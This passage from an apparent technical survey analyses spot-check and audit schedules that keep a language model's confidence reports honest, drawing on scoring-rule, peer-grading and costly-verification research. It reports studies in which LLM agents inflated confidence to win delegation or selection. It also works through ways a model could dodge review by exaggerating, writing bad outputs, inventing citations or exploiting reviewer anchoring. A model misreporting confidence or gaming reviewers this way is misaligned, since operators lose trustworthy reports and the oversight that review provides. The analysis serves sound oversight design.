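Few of these extra reviews catch an error. Suppose, as before, that the model honestly reports 0.97 for the 8,000 confident outputs and 0.72 for the 2,000 doubtful ones. A spot-check finds an error 3% of the time, compared with 28% for a review of a doubtful output. With a 5% floor, experts review 400 confident outputs a day and catch about 12 of the 240 errors in the confident group. If the operator can't hire more experts and takes those 400 reviews from the doubtful outputs, the experts catch 460 errors a day instead of 560, and the operator has to discard 400 doubtful outputs or leave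 them waiting.

Under the earlier valuation, a correct released output is worth 1 to the operator, a wrong one −9 and a reviewed one 0. Releasing an output with belief 0.97 is then worth 0.7 on average, so releasing all 8,000 confident outputs would be worth 5,600 a day. A 5% floor sends 400 of them to review, which reduces that value by 280. If the operator reviewed outputs only to catch errors, it would review every output with belief below 0.9 and none above.

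The benefit of the floor is honest reports, so its value depends on what the model would report without it. In the worst case, the model would report at least 0.9 for everything. The 10,000 released outputs would then be worth only 2,000 a day, and even a 60% floor would be better. If the reports would have stayed mostly honest anyway, the floor is worth much less. An operator with no labels for outputs reported above 0.9 can't tell which case applies.

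### The least rate that a payment limit allows

On average, any positive review rate keeps reports honest if the operator divides by it correctly. A minimum rate appears once the operator limits the size of the payments. Under the combined reward, the review probability times the payment spread must equal 2r. If the spread may not exceed M, then

π(r) ≥ 2r/M.

With M = 20, the operator must review at least 5% of outputs reported at 0.5 and 10% of those reported at 1. Clipping larger payments to fit the limit would break the incentive to report honestly, as the previous section showed, so the operator can meet a lower limit only by reviewing more outputs.

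The minimum review rate rises with confidence, which is the opposite of reviewing whatever looks doubtful. This holds for every strictly proper score that rewards correct outputs, because the slope of the expected-score curve never falls as the reported confidence r rises. The label therefore affects the score most when the report is confident.

For a human contractor, M is a sum of money. Reward points in training have no monetary cost, so there M serves to limit noise. If the operator reviews at exactly the minimum rate, the variance of the centred score for an honest report is 2r²(1 − r)M. At a report of 0.95, that is 1.8 for M = 20 and 3.6 for M = 40. Halving every payment would allow half the review rate but would also halve the penalty for misreporting.

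In their work on decision markets, Chen and colleagues show how to combine such a minimum with the decision maker's preferences. The decision maker gives each action the lowest probability that the budget allows, then adds all the remaining probability to the preferred action. This does not raise the average payment, because under a strictly proper payment the experts' average earnings do not depend on the probabilities.

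The operator prefers to review outputs with reported confidence below 0.9 and release those above it. The recipe therefore reviews every output below 0.9 and a fraction 2r/M of those above. With M = 20, the rate at 0.97 is 9.7%, or 776 spot-checks a day. The minimum rate rises only from 9% to 10% between 0.9 and 1, so a flat 10% floor adds just 24 reviews a day and is easier to explain.

### The rates that minimise noise

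Suppose the operator has a fixed number of reviews and wants the scores to be as stable as possible. For an honest report, the centred score has variance v/π, where v is the variance under full review. The sum of these variances over all outputs is smallest when π is proportional to √v. For the combined reward, √v = 2r√(r(1 − r)).

| Report | Least rate with M = 20 | Relative rate that minimises noise |
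|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The two columns move in opposite directions above 0.75. An output honestly reported at 0.99 confidence is almost always correct, so its label is nearly predictable and adds little noise. The minimum-noise rule therefore assigns more reviews to outputs whose labels are less predictable.

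This reasoning assumes the reports are accurate. Suppose 4,000 of the confident outputs carry a report of 0.95, the other 4,000 carry 0.99, and the operator has 400 reviews. The minimum-noise rule assigns 271 reviews to the first group and 129 to the second, so it reviews 3.2% of the second group. If the outputs in that group are right 99% of the time, each score there has a variance of 1.2. If they are right only 80% of the time, the variance is about 24, and the operator has the fewest reviews where the model is most overconfident.

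The rule also gives no reviews to a report of exactly 1, so an operator who uses it should keep every rate at or above 2r/M. The gain is modest. In this example, the rule lowers the total variance by 11% compared with reviewing 5% of each group.

### Spot-checks in peer grading

Teachers who let students grade each other's work have to decide how often to check the graders. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a scheme in which a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. The grader's reward for a checked grade depends on agreement with the assistant, and every unchecked grade earns the same flat reward. The group had already used a scheme of this kind in a large class over three years.

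To make careful grading worthwhile, the probability of a check must be at least the student's effort, measured in points, divided by how much that effort raises the expected reward when a check happens. If a student would give up 1 point to avoid reading an essay properly, and reading it properly raises the expected reward on a check by 10 points, the assistant has to check at least 10% of grades. As with 2r/M, a larger reward allows fewer checks.

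Peer prediction rewards unchecked students by comparing their grades with those of other students. Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the widely applicable peer-prediction schemes they knew of, using one instead of a flat reward never lowers the number of checks needed and can raise it. Students can agree with each other by grading on something easy to see, such as an essay's length or its grammatical mistakes. The assistant then has to check often enough to outweigh the reward for matching everyone else. Under a flat reward, students gain nothing by matching each other.

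Gao and colleagues used the same check probability for every grade and left probabilities that depend on the reported grade to future work. Zarkoob and colleagues worked out the best such probabilities for a case with two grades, where students earn a reward only if the assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants each judge an assignment correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of grading.

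If the check probability is the same for both answers, the assistant must check half of the assignments to make reading worthwhile, because a student who reads nothing and always answers "good" agrees with the assistant 74% of the time. Under the best rule that depends on the answer, the assistant checks about 10% of students who answer "good" and 29% of those who answer "poor". A lazy student then wins the reward 7.5% of the time with either answer, and a careful one wins it 11.5% of the time. The extra 4 percentage points, multiplied by a reward of 25, exactly cover the effort of reading.

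With three graders per assignment, the assistant's workload falls from 0.5 to 0.18 assignments per assignment handed in. With ten graders, it is 0.23, because at least one "poor" is more likely. The report-dependent rule also works with smaller rewards. In this example, it needs a reward of at least 7.2 times the effort, compared with 12.5 times for a single check probability.

Once an assistant has graded an assignment to check one student, scoring the other students who graded it takes no extra work. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that always scoring them still raises the overall workload, because the extra checks also reward students who give the lazy answer.

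Their rule checks the rarer answer more often, which in the operator's case would mean checking the doubtful reports more often. This doesn't contradict π ≥ 2r/M, because a student grades somebody else's work. A model that wrote the outputs itself could earn more under their rule by writing a bad output and calling it poor. It would then have a 29% chance of a check and an almost certain reward.

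An operator who uses a separate model only to rate outputs needs fewer spot-checks. The plain Brier penalty is safe for the rating model because that model can't make an output worse. Under full review, the spread of that penalty is 2r − 1, so the minimum review rate at r = 0.95 with M = 20 is 4.5% instead of 9.5%. The rating model's score must stay out of the writing model's training, because the writing model could otherwise gain by making outputs worse.

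Spot checks can be used to improve grades as well as to encourage honesty. In *Optimal Spot-Checking for Improving Evaluation Accuracy of Peer Grading Systems*, Wang, An and Jiang choose the checks to make the final grades as accurate as possible, allowing for students who differ in reliability and in how much effort grading takes them. Teachers may want both honest reviews and accurate grades. *Mechanical TA 2* lets the instructor set the number of checks and change how the system chooses them, for example to target high grades. For each check, an assistant regrades the assignment and then marks the students' reviews of it on a ten-point scale.

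### Audits when punishment is limited

Economists have studied a similar question about borrowers, taxpayers and job applicants, who know things that an outsider can learn only by paying for an audit. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm that raises money for a project and alone sees how well it turned out. The firm has an incentive to claim a poor result so that it can pay back less. If the firm's claim fully determines whether it is audited, the best contract is an ordinary bond, under which the firm makes a fixed payment or, if the result is too poor to cover it, defaults and is audited.

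In Townsend's contract, the payment has to be the same for all unaudited claims, for the same reason that all unreviewed reports must earn the same score. The contract audits low claims because a firm gains by understating its result. A model can instead avoid a penalty by overstating its confidence, so the audits needed to deter this are those of high-confidence reports.

Townsend also showed that random audits can be better than certain ones. A firm that honestly reports a poor result sometimes avoids the cost of an audit, while the threat of one still deters other firms from lying. If a caught liar can be punished without limit, the audit probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but not zero, because then nothing would deter lying. Similarly, the smallest π allowed by the rule π ≥ 2r/M approaches zero as M grows but never reaches it.

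Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, credits Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) with generalising Townsend's model to random inspection. In tax audit theory, the best policies also reward taxpayers whom an audit finds truthful. The centred score similarly gives an output more if an expert finds it correct than if the operator releases it.

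Li's own model has an employer who must choose among applicants, cannot use money, and can punish an exaggerated claim only by firing the person after a while. Let P be an applicant's chance of getting the job with a given claim, φ the chance with the weakest claim, and c the share of the job's benefit that firing takes away. The employer then has to inspect a successful applicant with probability

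(1 − φ/P)/c.

If the weakest claim has a 10% chance and a strong claim has a 40% chance, the employer must inspect 75% of strong claims when c = 1 and 94% when c = 0.8. When c = 0.7, the formula gives 107%, which is impossible, so the employer has to lower the chance for strong claims to one third. Inspecting every strong claim is then just enough.

The best policy often has two thresholds. If all claims are below the lower one, the employer hires at random and inspects nobody. If the best claim lies between the two, the employer hires that applicant and randomly decides whether to inspect them. If any claims exceed the upper one, the employer hires at random from among those applicants and always inspects the one hired. Treating the weakest claims alike saves inspections because it gives weak applicants a better chance of being hired, so they have less to gain from exaggerating.

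The operator can also review fewer confident outputs by giving up distinctions among doubtful reports. An earlier curve was flat up to a belief of 0.3, which let the operator discard weaker outputs unreviewed. If the curve is flat up to 0.8 instead, its slope above that point is 2(r − 0.8). With M = 20, the lowest possible review rate at 0.97 is then 1.7%, or 136 spot-checks a day instead of 776. Among outputs with beliefs above 0.8, misreporting by a small amount still lowers the expected score by (r − q)².

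The drawback is that every output with a belief below 0.8 earns 0. The model then has no incentive to turn an answer that is 30% likely to be correct into one that is 70% likely, which is close to the behaviour on hard questions that worried Tan and colleagues. To reward improvements to doubtful outputs, the curve must already rise below 0.8. Its slope can't fall as belief increases, so any such reward adds to the spot-checks needed for the most confident outputs.

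Committing to a review rate is difficult in practice. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, a 2019 paper on group decisions with private information, the decision maker has to commit to checks that never find a lie, because under the best rule nobody lies. The operator's problem is milder, since spot-checks of honest reports do find some errors. But 97% of them confirm that the output was correct, so a manager who reads the review log will be tempted to lower the floor. Setting the rate in advance from M, rather than from the number of errors found last month, makes lowering it harder to justify.

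Some organisations can commit only to how many audits they will do. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study how an auditor who can check a fixed number of people should decide how much to give each person, when everyone wants as much as possible. In the best scheme, the auditor chooses at random whom to check from those whose claims exceed a cutoff.

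If the operator fixes the number of spot-checks, the spot-check rate falls when reports drift upwards. If 9,500 outputs instead of 8,000 are reported at 0.9 or above, 400 spot-checks cover only 4.2% of them, and the largest spread grows from 40 to 47.5. The drift also leaves 1,500 fewer doubtful outputs to review, which gives the operator more than enough capacity to keep the rate at 5%.

### Comparing the schedules

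A uniform review rate is the simplest schedule. Under plain weighting, a mistake in the recorded rate only rescales every payment, so the incentive to report honestly remains. A uniform rate also works before anyone knows whether the reports separate correct outputs from wrong ones, so it suits the first weeks of a new system. Once the reports are informative, it wastes most of the experts' time. At 2,400 reviews a day, it catches 192 of the 800 errors.

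Reviewing every output with confidence below 0.9, with a minimum review rate of 5% above that, also takes 2,400 reviews and catches 572 errors. Its weakness is the abrupt change in review rate at 0.9, where any mistake in the weights has a large effect.

The falling review rate π(r) = 1 − 0.9r has no jump, and moving a report from 0.89 to 0.90 lowers the chance of review only from 19.9% to 19%. But under this rate experts review just 704 of the 2,000 doubtful outputs, and about 363 errors among the rest go into use. The rate is also lowest at a report of 1, where the payment limit requires it to be highest.

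The mixed rule that Zhang and colleagues simulated spreads a tenth of the review budget evenly over all outputs. With 2,000 reviews and 10,000 outputs, that is 200 reviews, so each output's chance of review has a floor of 2%, not 10%.

For a model that writes and rates its own outputs, the best default is to review every output below the cutoff and each output above it with at least a minimum probability, which should be set based on M. The table assumes honest reports of 0.97 and 0.72 and the centred score. The last column shows the model's reward when it reports 1 for an output that an expert finds wrong, which is the largest reward in absolute value.

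| Schedule | Reviews a day | Errors caught, of 800 | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 24% | 2,400 | 192 | −7 |
| Falling rate, 1 − 0.9r | 1,720 | 228 | −19 |
| Minimum-noise rates | 2,400 | 269 | no limit |
| All below 0.9, 2% above | 2,160 | 565 | −99 |
| All below 0.9, 5% above | 2,400 | 572 | −39 |
| All below 0.9, 10% above | 2,800 | 584 | −19 |
| All below 0.9, 2r/20 above | 2,776 | 583 | −19 |
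| All below 0.9, 2(r − 0.8)/20 above, no reward below 0.8 | 2,136 | 564 | −20 |

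## When avoiding review is worth something to the model

Dividing the score by the review probability makes the model's average score independent of the chance of review. The schedules above therefore keep reports honest as long as nothing else the model gains depends on review. The escape benefit, b, is whatever the model gains, apart from the score, when its output is released rather than reviewed.

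An operator can create an escape benefit without meaning to. If reviewers take off half a point for poor formatting and find it in one output in five, release without review is worth 0.1 points on average, because released outputs never lose those marks. Deducting 0.1 for each review to save expert time has the same effect. The benefit can be much larger if a training pipeline also gives a task reward of 1 for each correct output and counts unreviewed outputs as correct. An output that the model believes is correct with probability q then gains 1 − q from release, so the benefit is largest for the outputs the model thinks are least likely to be correct.

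*The Confidence Game* tests a language model whose only reward is a fee, earned whenever a user delegates a task to it. The user sees the result only after delegating, and the model's confidence reports are not scored, so only its reputation restrains it. When the researchers told the model its true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when it was asked directly and by 0.192 when the fee depended on the answer. Among answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, accuracy was 86.8% without the fee and 74.0% with it.

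### How far the reports move

Let η be the weight on the score, meaning the number by which the operator multiplies every score payment. With the combined reward, a model with belief q that reports r expects

η[q² − (r − q)²] + b(1 − π(r)).

At a hard cutoff, a small exaggeration can turn certain review into release. If the model's belief is a distance d below the cutoff, reporting the cutoff itself loses ηd² in score and gains b. The model therefore benefits from exaggerating whenever its belief is within √(b/η) of the cutoff. For b = 0.1 and η = 1, this distance is 0.32. A 5% review floor above the cutoff lowers the gain to 0.095 and the distance to 0.31. With a cutoff of 0.9, the model then reports 0.9 whenever its belief is between 0.59 and 0.9.

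In the running example, the 2,000 doubtful outputs have a belief of 0.72. Reporting 0.9 for them loses 0.03 and gains 0.095, so the model does so for all of them and they escape certain review. The problem is worse with default credit, where reporting 0.9 gains 0.95 and loses 0.81 even for an output that is certainly wrong.

A review rate that falls smoothly has no such jump. The best report is the one at which a little more exaggeration costs as much as it gains, which gives

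r = q − bπ′(r)/(2η).

If the review rate falls linearly from 1 at a report of 0 to 0.05 at a report of 1, its slope π′ is −0.95, and reports rise by about 0.05. An operator who knew b could subtract this shift. But reports can't exceed 1, so all beliefs above about 0.95 produce a report of 1, and no correction can separate them.

A constant review rate has a slope of zero, so it causes no shift, whatever b is. The table compares the three rules in the running example, first with no escape benefit and then with b = 0.1.

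| Review rule | Reviews a day | Errors caught, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All below 0.9, 5% above | 2,400 → 500 | 572 → 40 |
| Falling rate, 1 − 0.95r | 1,260 → 942 | 196 → 164 |
| Uniform 24% | 2,400 → 2,400 | 192 → 192 |

The hard cutoff catches by far the most errors when reports are honest and the fewest when they are not. Here it keeps reports honest as long as avoiding review is worth at most 0.034 to the model, because a model with confidence 0.72 gains by exaggerating only above that value.

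The benefit of avoiding review can also be negative. If experts correct the outputs they review and the model gets credit for the corrected version, the model gains from review and its reports drift down instead. With b = −0.1, the model's best report for an output with belief 0.97 is just under 0.9, and all 10,000 outputs go to the experts.

### Taking the benefit away

The simplest remedy is to remove the benefit of avoiding review. An operator can drop the penalty for reviewer time and divide formatting penalties by π(r), as it does with the score. It also needs to divide the task reward by π(r) and give no task reward for unreviewed outputs.

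If the model's benefit from avoiding review can't be removed, the operator can subtract it from the model's score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies decision makers whose advisers care about the decision. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is a relative of the hall's owner. Boutilier proved that the payment to such an adviser, which he calls a compensation rule, makes honesty optimal if and only if it equals an ordinary proper score minus the adviser's benefit from the decision actually taken. The mayor would therefore pay the forecaster a proper score and, whenever the ceremony moves indoors, deduct what the booking is worth to the forecaster.

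For confidence reports, the operator deducts b from the reward for every released output, where b is the model's benefit from avoiding review. If b is 0.1, a released output reported at 0.95 gets 0.80 under the centred score instead of 0.90, and the benefit makes up the difference. No weighting is needed, because the operator always knows whether it released an output. The operator can also keep the cutoff secret, as long as it promises to deduct the benefit of whichever outcome occurs. Secrecy alone weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

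Unlike a model in training, human advisers can refuse to take part, and may do so if the deduction leaves them worse off. Boutilier works out how much more the decision maker must then pay. A contractor who believes that unreported work goes straight into use would rather stay silent than report a belief below 0.32, because an honest report earns q², which is less than the 0.1 earned by staying silent. Sending all unreported work to review removes this incentive.

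All of this requires the operator to know b. Boutilier argues that decision makers usually have a rough idea of it, just as a chief strategy officer knows roughly what a division head would gain from a new research project. If the operator knows each benefit to within δ, the adviser can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the operator errs consistently, such as by always using the lowest plausible value.

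A small gain can move reports a long way, because the distance depends on the square root of the gain. If the operator underestimates a benefit of 0.1 by 5%, the leftover benefit is only 0.005, but the model still gains by exaggerating when its belief is within 0.07 of the cutoff. Overestimating has the opposite effect and can do more harm. In the running example, a 6% overestimate makes the model better off reporting just below 0.9 on the 8,000 confident outputs, which sends all of them to review.

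### Making exaggeration cost more

A heavier score (a larger η) reduces the distortion without requiring an exact figure for b, but it also makes payments larger and more variable. With b = 0.1 and a 5% floor, η = 3 is enough to keep reports honest for outputs with belief 0.72. Narrowing the band of exaggeration to 0.05 takes η = 38, which makes every payment 38 times as large as at η = 1 and the variance about 1,400 times as large. If the payment spread has a fixed limit M, the lowest review rate becomes 2ηr/M, so a heavier score requires more reviews.

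Alternatively, the operator can accept the exaggeration and raise the cutoff to allow for it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an AI agent that earns a proper score and also values approval to act. They show that approving every report at or above a "reserve" selects exactly the agents that deserve it. Under the Brier score, the reserve is the lowest acceptable belief plus √(b/η). If b/η is 0.0025 and the operator wants to release outputs with beliefs of 0.9 or more, it should set the cutoff at 0.95. The model then reports 0.95 for every output with a belief between 0.9 and 0.95. For beliefs below 0.9, it would lose more score by reporting 0.95 than approval is worth to it.

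This works only when b is small compared with the weight on the score, and even then the reports stay dishonest. The largest possible exaggeration from 0.9 is a report of 1, which lowers the expected reward by 0.01η, so b can be at most 0.01η. With b = 0.1, η must be at least 10 if outputs above the cutoff are never reviewed.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict is unavoidable. An approval rule that perfectly separates good cases from bad ones can't be a straight-line function of the report, and any rule that isn't a straight-line function distorts reports in a way that no single correction undoes. The rule has to be steep, but it doesn't need a sudden jump. In the example with a reserve of 0.95, the chance of release could rise from 0 to 1 as the report goes from 0.925 to 0.95.

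Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, approach the problem as one of deterrence. One agent proposes an action with an explanation, and another audits some of the proposals. A misleading proposal gains V if it gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. If p is the chance of exposure and explanations cost nothing to write, honesty pays when

p(V + L) ≥ V.

With V = 1 and L = 2, p must be at least one third. If V = 2 and L = 1, it must be at least two thirds.

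The paper tested the idea with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, playing both a trader and a risk manager. With audits of 30% of proposals, only 0.2% of approved trades broke the risk limits when V was 1 and L was 2, and 0.4% when V was 2 and L was 1. The paper attributes these low rates to the audits. But the chance of exposure can't exceed the audit rate, so the condition fails in both settings and misreporting should have been worthwhile. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% with no audits. The risk manager's rule of rejecting borderline proposals without structured claims, or a trader that rarely tried to cheat, explains the result better.

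The condition needs a change before it applies to confidence reports, because a wrong output doesn't prove exaggeration. One in ten outputs honestly reported at 0.9 is wrong too. The operator can only fine every wrong output that spot-checks find above the cutoff, which happens with probability π(1 − q). Exaggeration then fails to pay when

π(1 − q)L ≥ (1 − π)b.

For b = 0.1 and a 5% spot-check rate, a fine of 6.8 deters a model with a belief of 0.72 from exaggerating. At a belief of 0.9, the model breaks even with a fine of 19. Doubling the spot-check rate to 10% lowers this break-even fine to 9.

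With a fine of 19, the benefit and the fine together are worth 0.95(q − 0.9) on average for any report above the cutoff. This is nearly the one-tenth share of the operator's value described in an earlier section, and it is negative whenever the belief q is below 0.9. Adding it to the centred score makes honest reporting optimal for every belief.

The fine is also much less sensitive than a flat charge to errors in the operator's estimate of b. A model whose confidence is d below the cutoff loses d² + 0.95d by exaggerating, compared with d² under the flat charge. If the operator underestimates b by 5%, the model gains from exaggerating only when its confidence is within 0.005 of the cutoff, rather than 0.07. The drawback is a larger payment spread, which rises from 38 to 57 at a report of 0.95.

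### Audited pivot scoring

Zhou and colleagues tested both compensation and a penalty of this kind on language models. Six agents, built on two small Qwen models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search the web for documents that answer a query. Each reports how likely its findings are to be relevant, and the platform uses the findings of the two agents with the highest reports. Selection is worth b = 1 to an agent, and the Brier score has weight η = 1. The cutoff for selection depends on the other agents' reports, but an agent still gains by exaggerating when b > ηd², where d is the distance from its honest report to the cutoff. With these values, the condition holds at every distance below 1, so the Brier score alone can't deter exaggeration.

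In the first experiment, the agents saw the payment rules and had to work out the consequences themselves. The platform froze each agent's findings and original confidence, then asked for a new report under each rule. The 0.218 rise in average confidence under a selection benefit, mentioned earlier, comes from this experiment. In the second experiment, each agent had a calculator that listed the expected payment for each possible report but did not identify the best one. The table covers 200 queries. The third column counts only agents whose original confidence was below the cutoff.

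| Payment | Calculator | Crossed the cutoff | Average distance from original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, asked again | No | 0% | 0.185 |
| Selection benefit | No | 95.8% | 0.387 |
| Benefit and Brier score | No | 51.6% | 0.225 |
| Benefit and Brier score | Yes | 75.3% | 0.325 |
| Same, with compensation | Yes | 2.1% | 0.007 |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.8% | 0.014 |

The calculator made exaggeration more common under the Brier score, as one would expect when exaggeration benefits the agent. The two compensated rules were tested only on agents with a calculator, so their results should be compared with 75.3%, not 51.6%. The experiment therefore does not show whether models would follow these rules unaided.

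Audited pivot scoring starts from Boutilier's rule, which deducts the selection benefit and pays a proper score. It also pays a selected agent if its findings prove relevant, and charges it for the loss its selection imposes on the others. If only one place is available, the charge equals the report of the agent it displaces. Suppose an agent believes its findings are 60% likely to be relevant, and its best rival reports 0.7. By reporting 0.71, the agent receives 0.6 on average and pays 0.7, so it expects to lose 0.1, plus 0.012 on the Brier score. Under Boutilier's rule alone, it would lose only the 0.012.

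The platform gets its labels by randomly auditing each agent with a fixed probability, 30% by default, whether or not it selected that agent, and it weights the payments accordingly.

Simple compensation was slightly better at preserving the original selection. For 92.5% of queries, the platform selected the same agents, in the same order, as their original confidence implied, compared with 85.5% under pivot scoring. The agents also chose the best-paid report more often under simple compensation, perhaps because its payments are easier to follow.

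To study the rules without the models' own mistakes, Zhou and colleagues replayed the data with a program that picks the report with the highest reward. Its reports were fully honest under both compensated rules. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the program's reward estimates, its choice changed in 18.6% of cases under simple compensation and 11.2% under pivot scoring. Increasing the weight on the Brier score could close this gap, but the weight would have to be about eight times as large.

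Exaggeration also made the platform's results worse in the replay. In a second task, six specialist agents diagnose database faults and the platform forwards two diagnoses. These met the benchmark's standard for success 62.7% of the time with the uncompensated Brier score and 90.7% of the time with pivot scoring.

A 10% audit rate raised the variance of payments to 15 times its full-audit level in the web task and 30 times in the database task. In more than half of the rounds, the platform audited none of the six agents. A centred score would remove part of this variance.

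The results depend most on the assumption that the platform knows the benefit of selection exactly. In the replay, a 5% error in either direction cut the share of queries with the right selection from 100% to 46.5% under pivot scoring and to about 15% under simple compensation. An underestimate of 5% leaves a benefit of 0.05. Under simple compensation, an agent within 0.22 of the cutoff then gains by exaggerating, and with six agents competing, at least one is nearly always that close. Pivot scoring narrows the distance to about 0.07 for the second place. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite weight on the score removes the problem, because an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by exaggerating if any benefit is left over.

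They also assume that the agents don't collude and care only about the average payment in the current round, and that their findings are fixed before they report. A reporter who dislikes risk needs a further correction. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known method that converts each payment using the inverse of the reporter's utility function, the curve that relates money to how much the reporter values it. Like compensation, this works only if the payer knows what the reporter wants.

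An operator knows the size of a benefit that its own payment rules create, but it may not know the size of a benefit that a model learned to value in earlier training, for example from human ratings that favoured confident answers. It could estimate such a benefit by randomly assigning outputs to a constant review rate or to the falling rate 1 − 0.95r, and telling the model which rate applies. If reports average 0.02 higher under the falling rate, the shift formula gives b = 0.04 for η = 1. The estimate will be too low if the model responds only partly to the incentive, as Zhou and colleagues' agents did without a calculator.

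## Reviewers who err and cheaper substitutes for review

Every payment so far treats the expert's verdict as the truth. Real reviewers sometimes pass a wrong output or fail a correct one, and a proper score then rewards the model for predicting the verdict. Suppose reviewers pass 10% of wrong outputs and fail 5% of correct ones. They pass an output with belief q with probability

0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.85q,

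and this is the report that scores best.

| Belief | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The best report still rises with belief, but it reaches the operator's cutoff of 0.9 only at a belief of 0.94. Outputs with beliefs between 0.90 and 0.94 therefore go to experts when the operator would rather release them. Lowering the cutoff to 0.865 fixes this, as does converting each report r back to a belief with (r − 0.10)/0.85.

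### Correcting the score for known error rates

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct the payment instead, so that the best report is the belief itself. Let e₁ be the chance that a reviewer fails a correct output and e₀ the chance that a reviewer passes a wrong one. The surrogate score is

- on a pass, [(1 − e₀)·S(r, 1) − e₁·S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁);
- on a fail, [(1 − e₁)·S(r, 0) − e₀·S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

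Averaged over the reviewer's mistakes, a correct output scores S(r, 1) and a wrong one scores S(r, 0), as if the reviewer never erred. The correction works for any proper score unless e₀ + e₁ = 1, in which case the verdict carries no information about correctness.

For the combined reward, the correction amounts to replacing the label y with

ŷ = (z − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁),

where z is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the example, a pass counts as 1.06 and a fail as −0.12. A report of 0.95 earns 1.11 on a pass and −1.13 on a fail, compared with 1.00 and −0.90 when reviewers are perfect.

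Correcting for reviewer error adds noise. Liu and colleagues show that the variance contains p(1 − p)/(1 − e₀ − e₁)² in place of q(1 − q), where p is the chance of a pass. That makes the variance 1.4 times as large at a belief of 0.72, 3.3 times at 0.97 and 7.7 times at 0.99. The increase is largest for confident outputs because nearly all of them are correct, so most of the fails are reviewer mistakes. Of 400 spot-checked outputs with belief 0.97, reviewers fail about 30, and 19 of those are correct.

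A second review of those 30 outputs removes most of the extra noise. If an output fails only when two reviewers independently fail it, just 0.25% of correct outputs fail, though 19% of wrong ones pass. With these rates, the formula gives a variance at 0.97 of 1.4 times the error-free level instead of 3.3 times, for 30 extra reviews a day. The second reviewer must not know about the first verdict, so these outputs should arrive mixed with others.

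The distortion returns if the operator's formula assumes the wrong error rates for reviewers. If reviewers fail 12% of correct outputs and the formula assumes 5%, the best report for a belief of 0.97 is 0.89, and all 8,000 confident outputs go to review. An operator can measure the rates by giving reviewers outputs whose correctness it already knows. Liu and colleagues estimate them without known answers, by collecting at least three judgments per question and comparing how often they agree. This requires similar questions, errors that are independent across judges, and knowledge of whether more than half of the true answers are "yes". Without that last fact, the method can't distinguish judges who report what they believe from judges who all report the opposite.

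On 14 sets of human forecasts, surrogate scores tracked forecasters' true accuracy better than other methods that use no known answers. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that asked people to forecast whether published studies would replicate. The organisers could rerun only a small share of the studies, so they used surrogate scores and estimated the error rates from the participants' predictions.

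The correction also assumes that the model cannot predict which mistakes reviewers will make. Suppose reviewers pass wrong outputs only when they contain invented citations that nobody looks up, and the model can recognise this kind of error. If an output is equally likely to be correct or to contain an invented citation, reviewers pass it 97.5% of the time, so ŷ averages 1.03 and the best report is 1.

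The incentive is worse when the model also writes the outputs, because it can earn more by inventing citations. If it reports a confidence of 1, an output with an invented citation always passes review and earns 1.12, while a correct output earns 1.00 on average because reviewers sometimes fail it. Adjusting the average error rates cannot fix this, so reviewers have to start looking up citations.

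### Why reviewers must not see the report

Suppose reviewers see the confidence report and their judgments move a fifth of the way towards it, so that an output with belief q and report r passes with probability 0.8q + 0.2r. The report that maximizes the combined reward is then four-thirds of the belief, capped at 1. The 2,000 doubtful outputs, with a belief of 0.72, get a report of 0.96 and go into use unreviewed.

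Psychologists call this pull anchoring, and language models that grade outputs show it too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested graders that could see an earlier score. It tried remedies on one numerical task, where neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that graders show a related tendency to confirm a suggested conclusion, even when they can use tools to gather their own evidence.

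Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, derives how much such influence costs. The paper considers advisers whose reports feed into a decision and who are later paid according to some label. A report should influence the decision, Della Penna argues, but "it must not write its own answer key". The result uses three quantities:

- The honest margin is how much more an honest report earns on average than a dishonest one.
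- The leakage, ε, is the largest gap between the chance of a given label and what that chance would be if the report could not influence the label. For a pass-or-fail label, it is the largest shift in the chance of a pass.
- The label sensitivity, L, is how far the payment for a fixed report can move when the label changes.

Leakage reduces the honest margin by at most 2Lε. The factor of 2 arises because errors in the label can lower the honest report's score and raise the dishonest report's score, each by up to Lε. Della Penna proves that no smaller bound holds in general.

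The combined reward has L = 2r, which is at most 2, and an honest margin of (r − q)². A leakage of one percentage point can therefore reduce that margin by 0.04, which is the whole penalty for misreporting by 0.2. The running example comes close to this worst case. Suppose reviewers are one point too lenient on outputs they know have a reported confidence of 0.9 or more, and one point too harsh on the rest. An honest report of 0.72 then earns 0.504, and so does a report of 0.9. With any larger tilt, the model gains by exaggerating. Dividing by the review probability does not change these averages.

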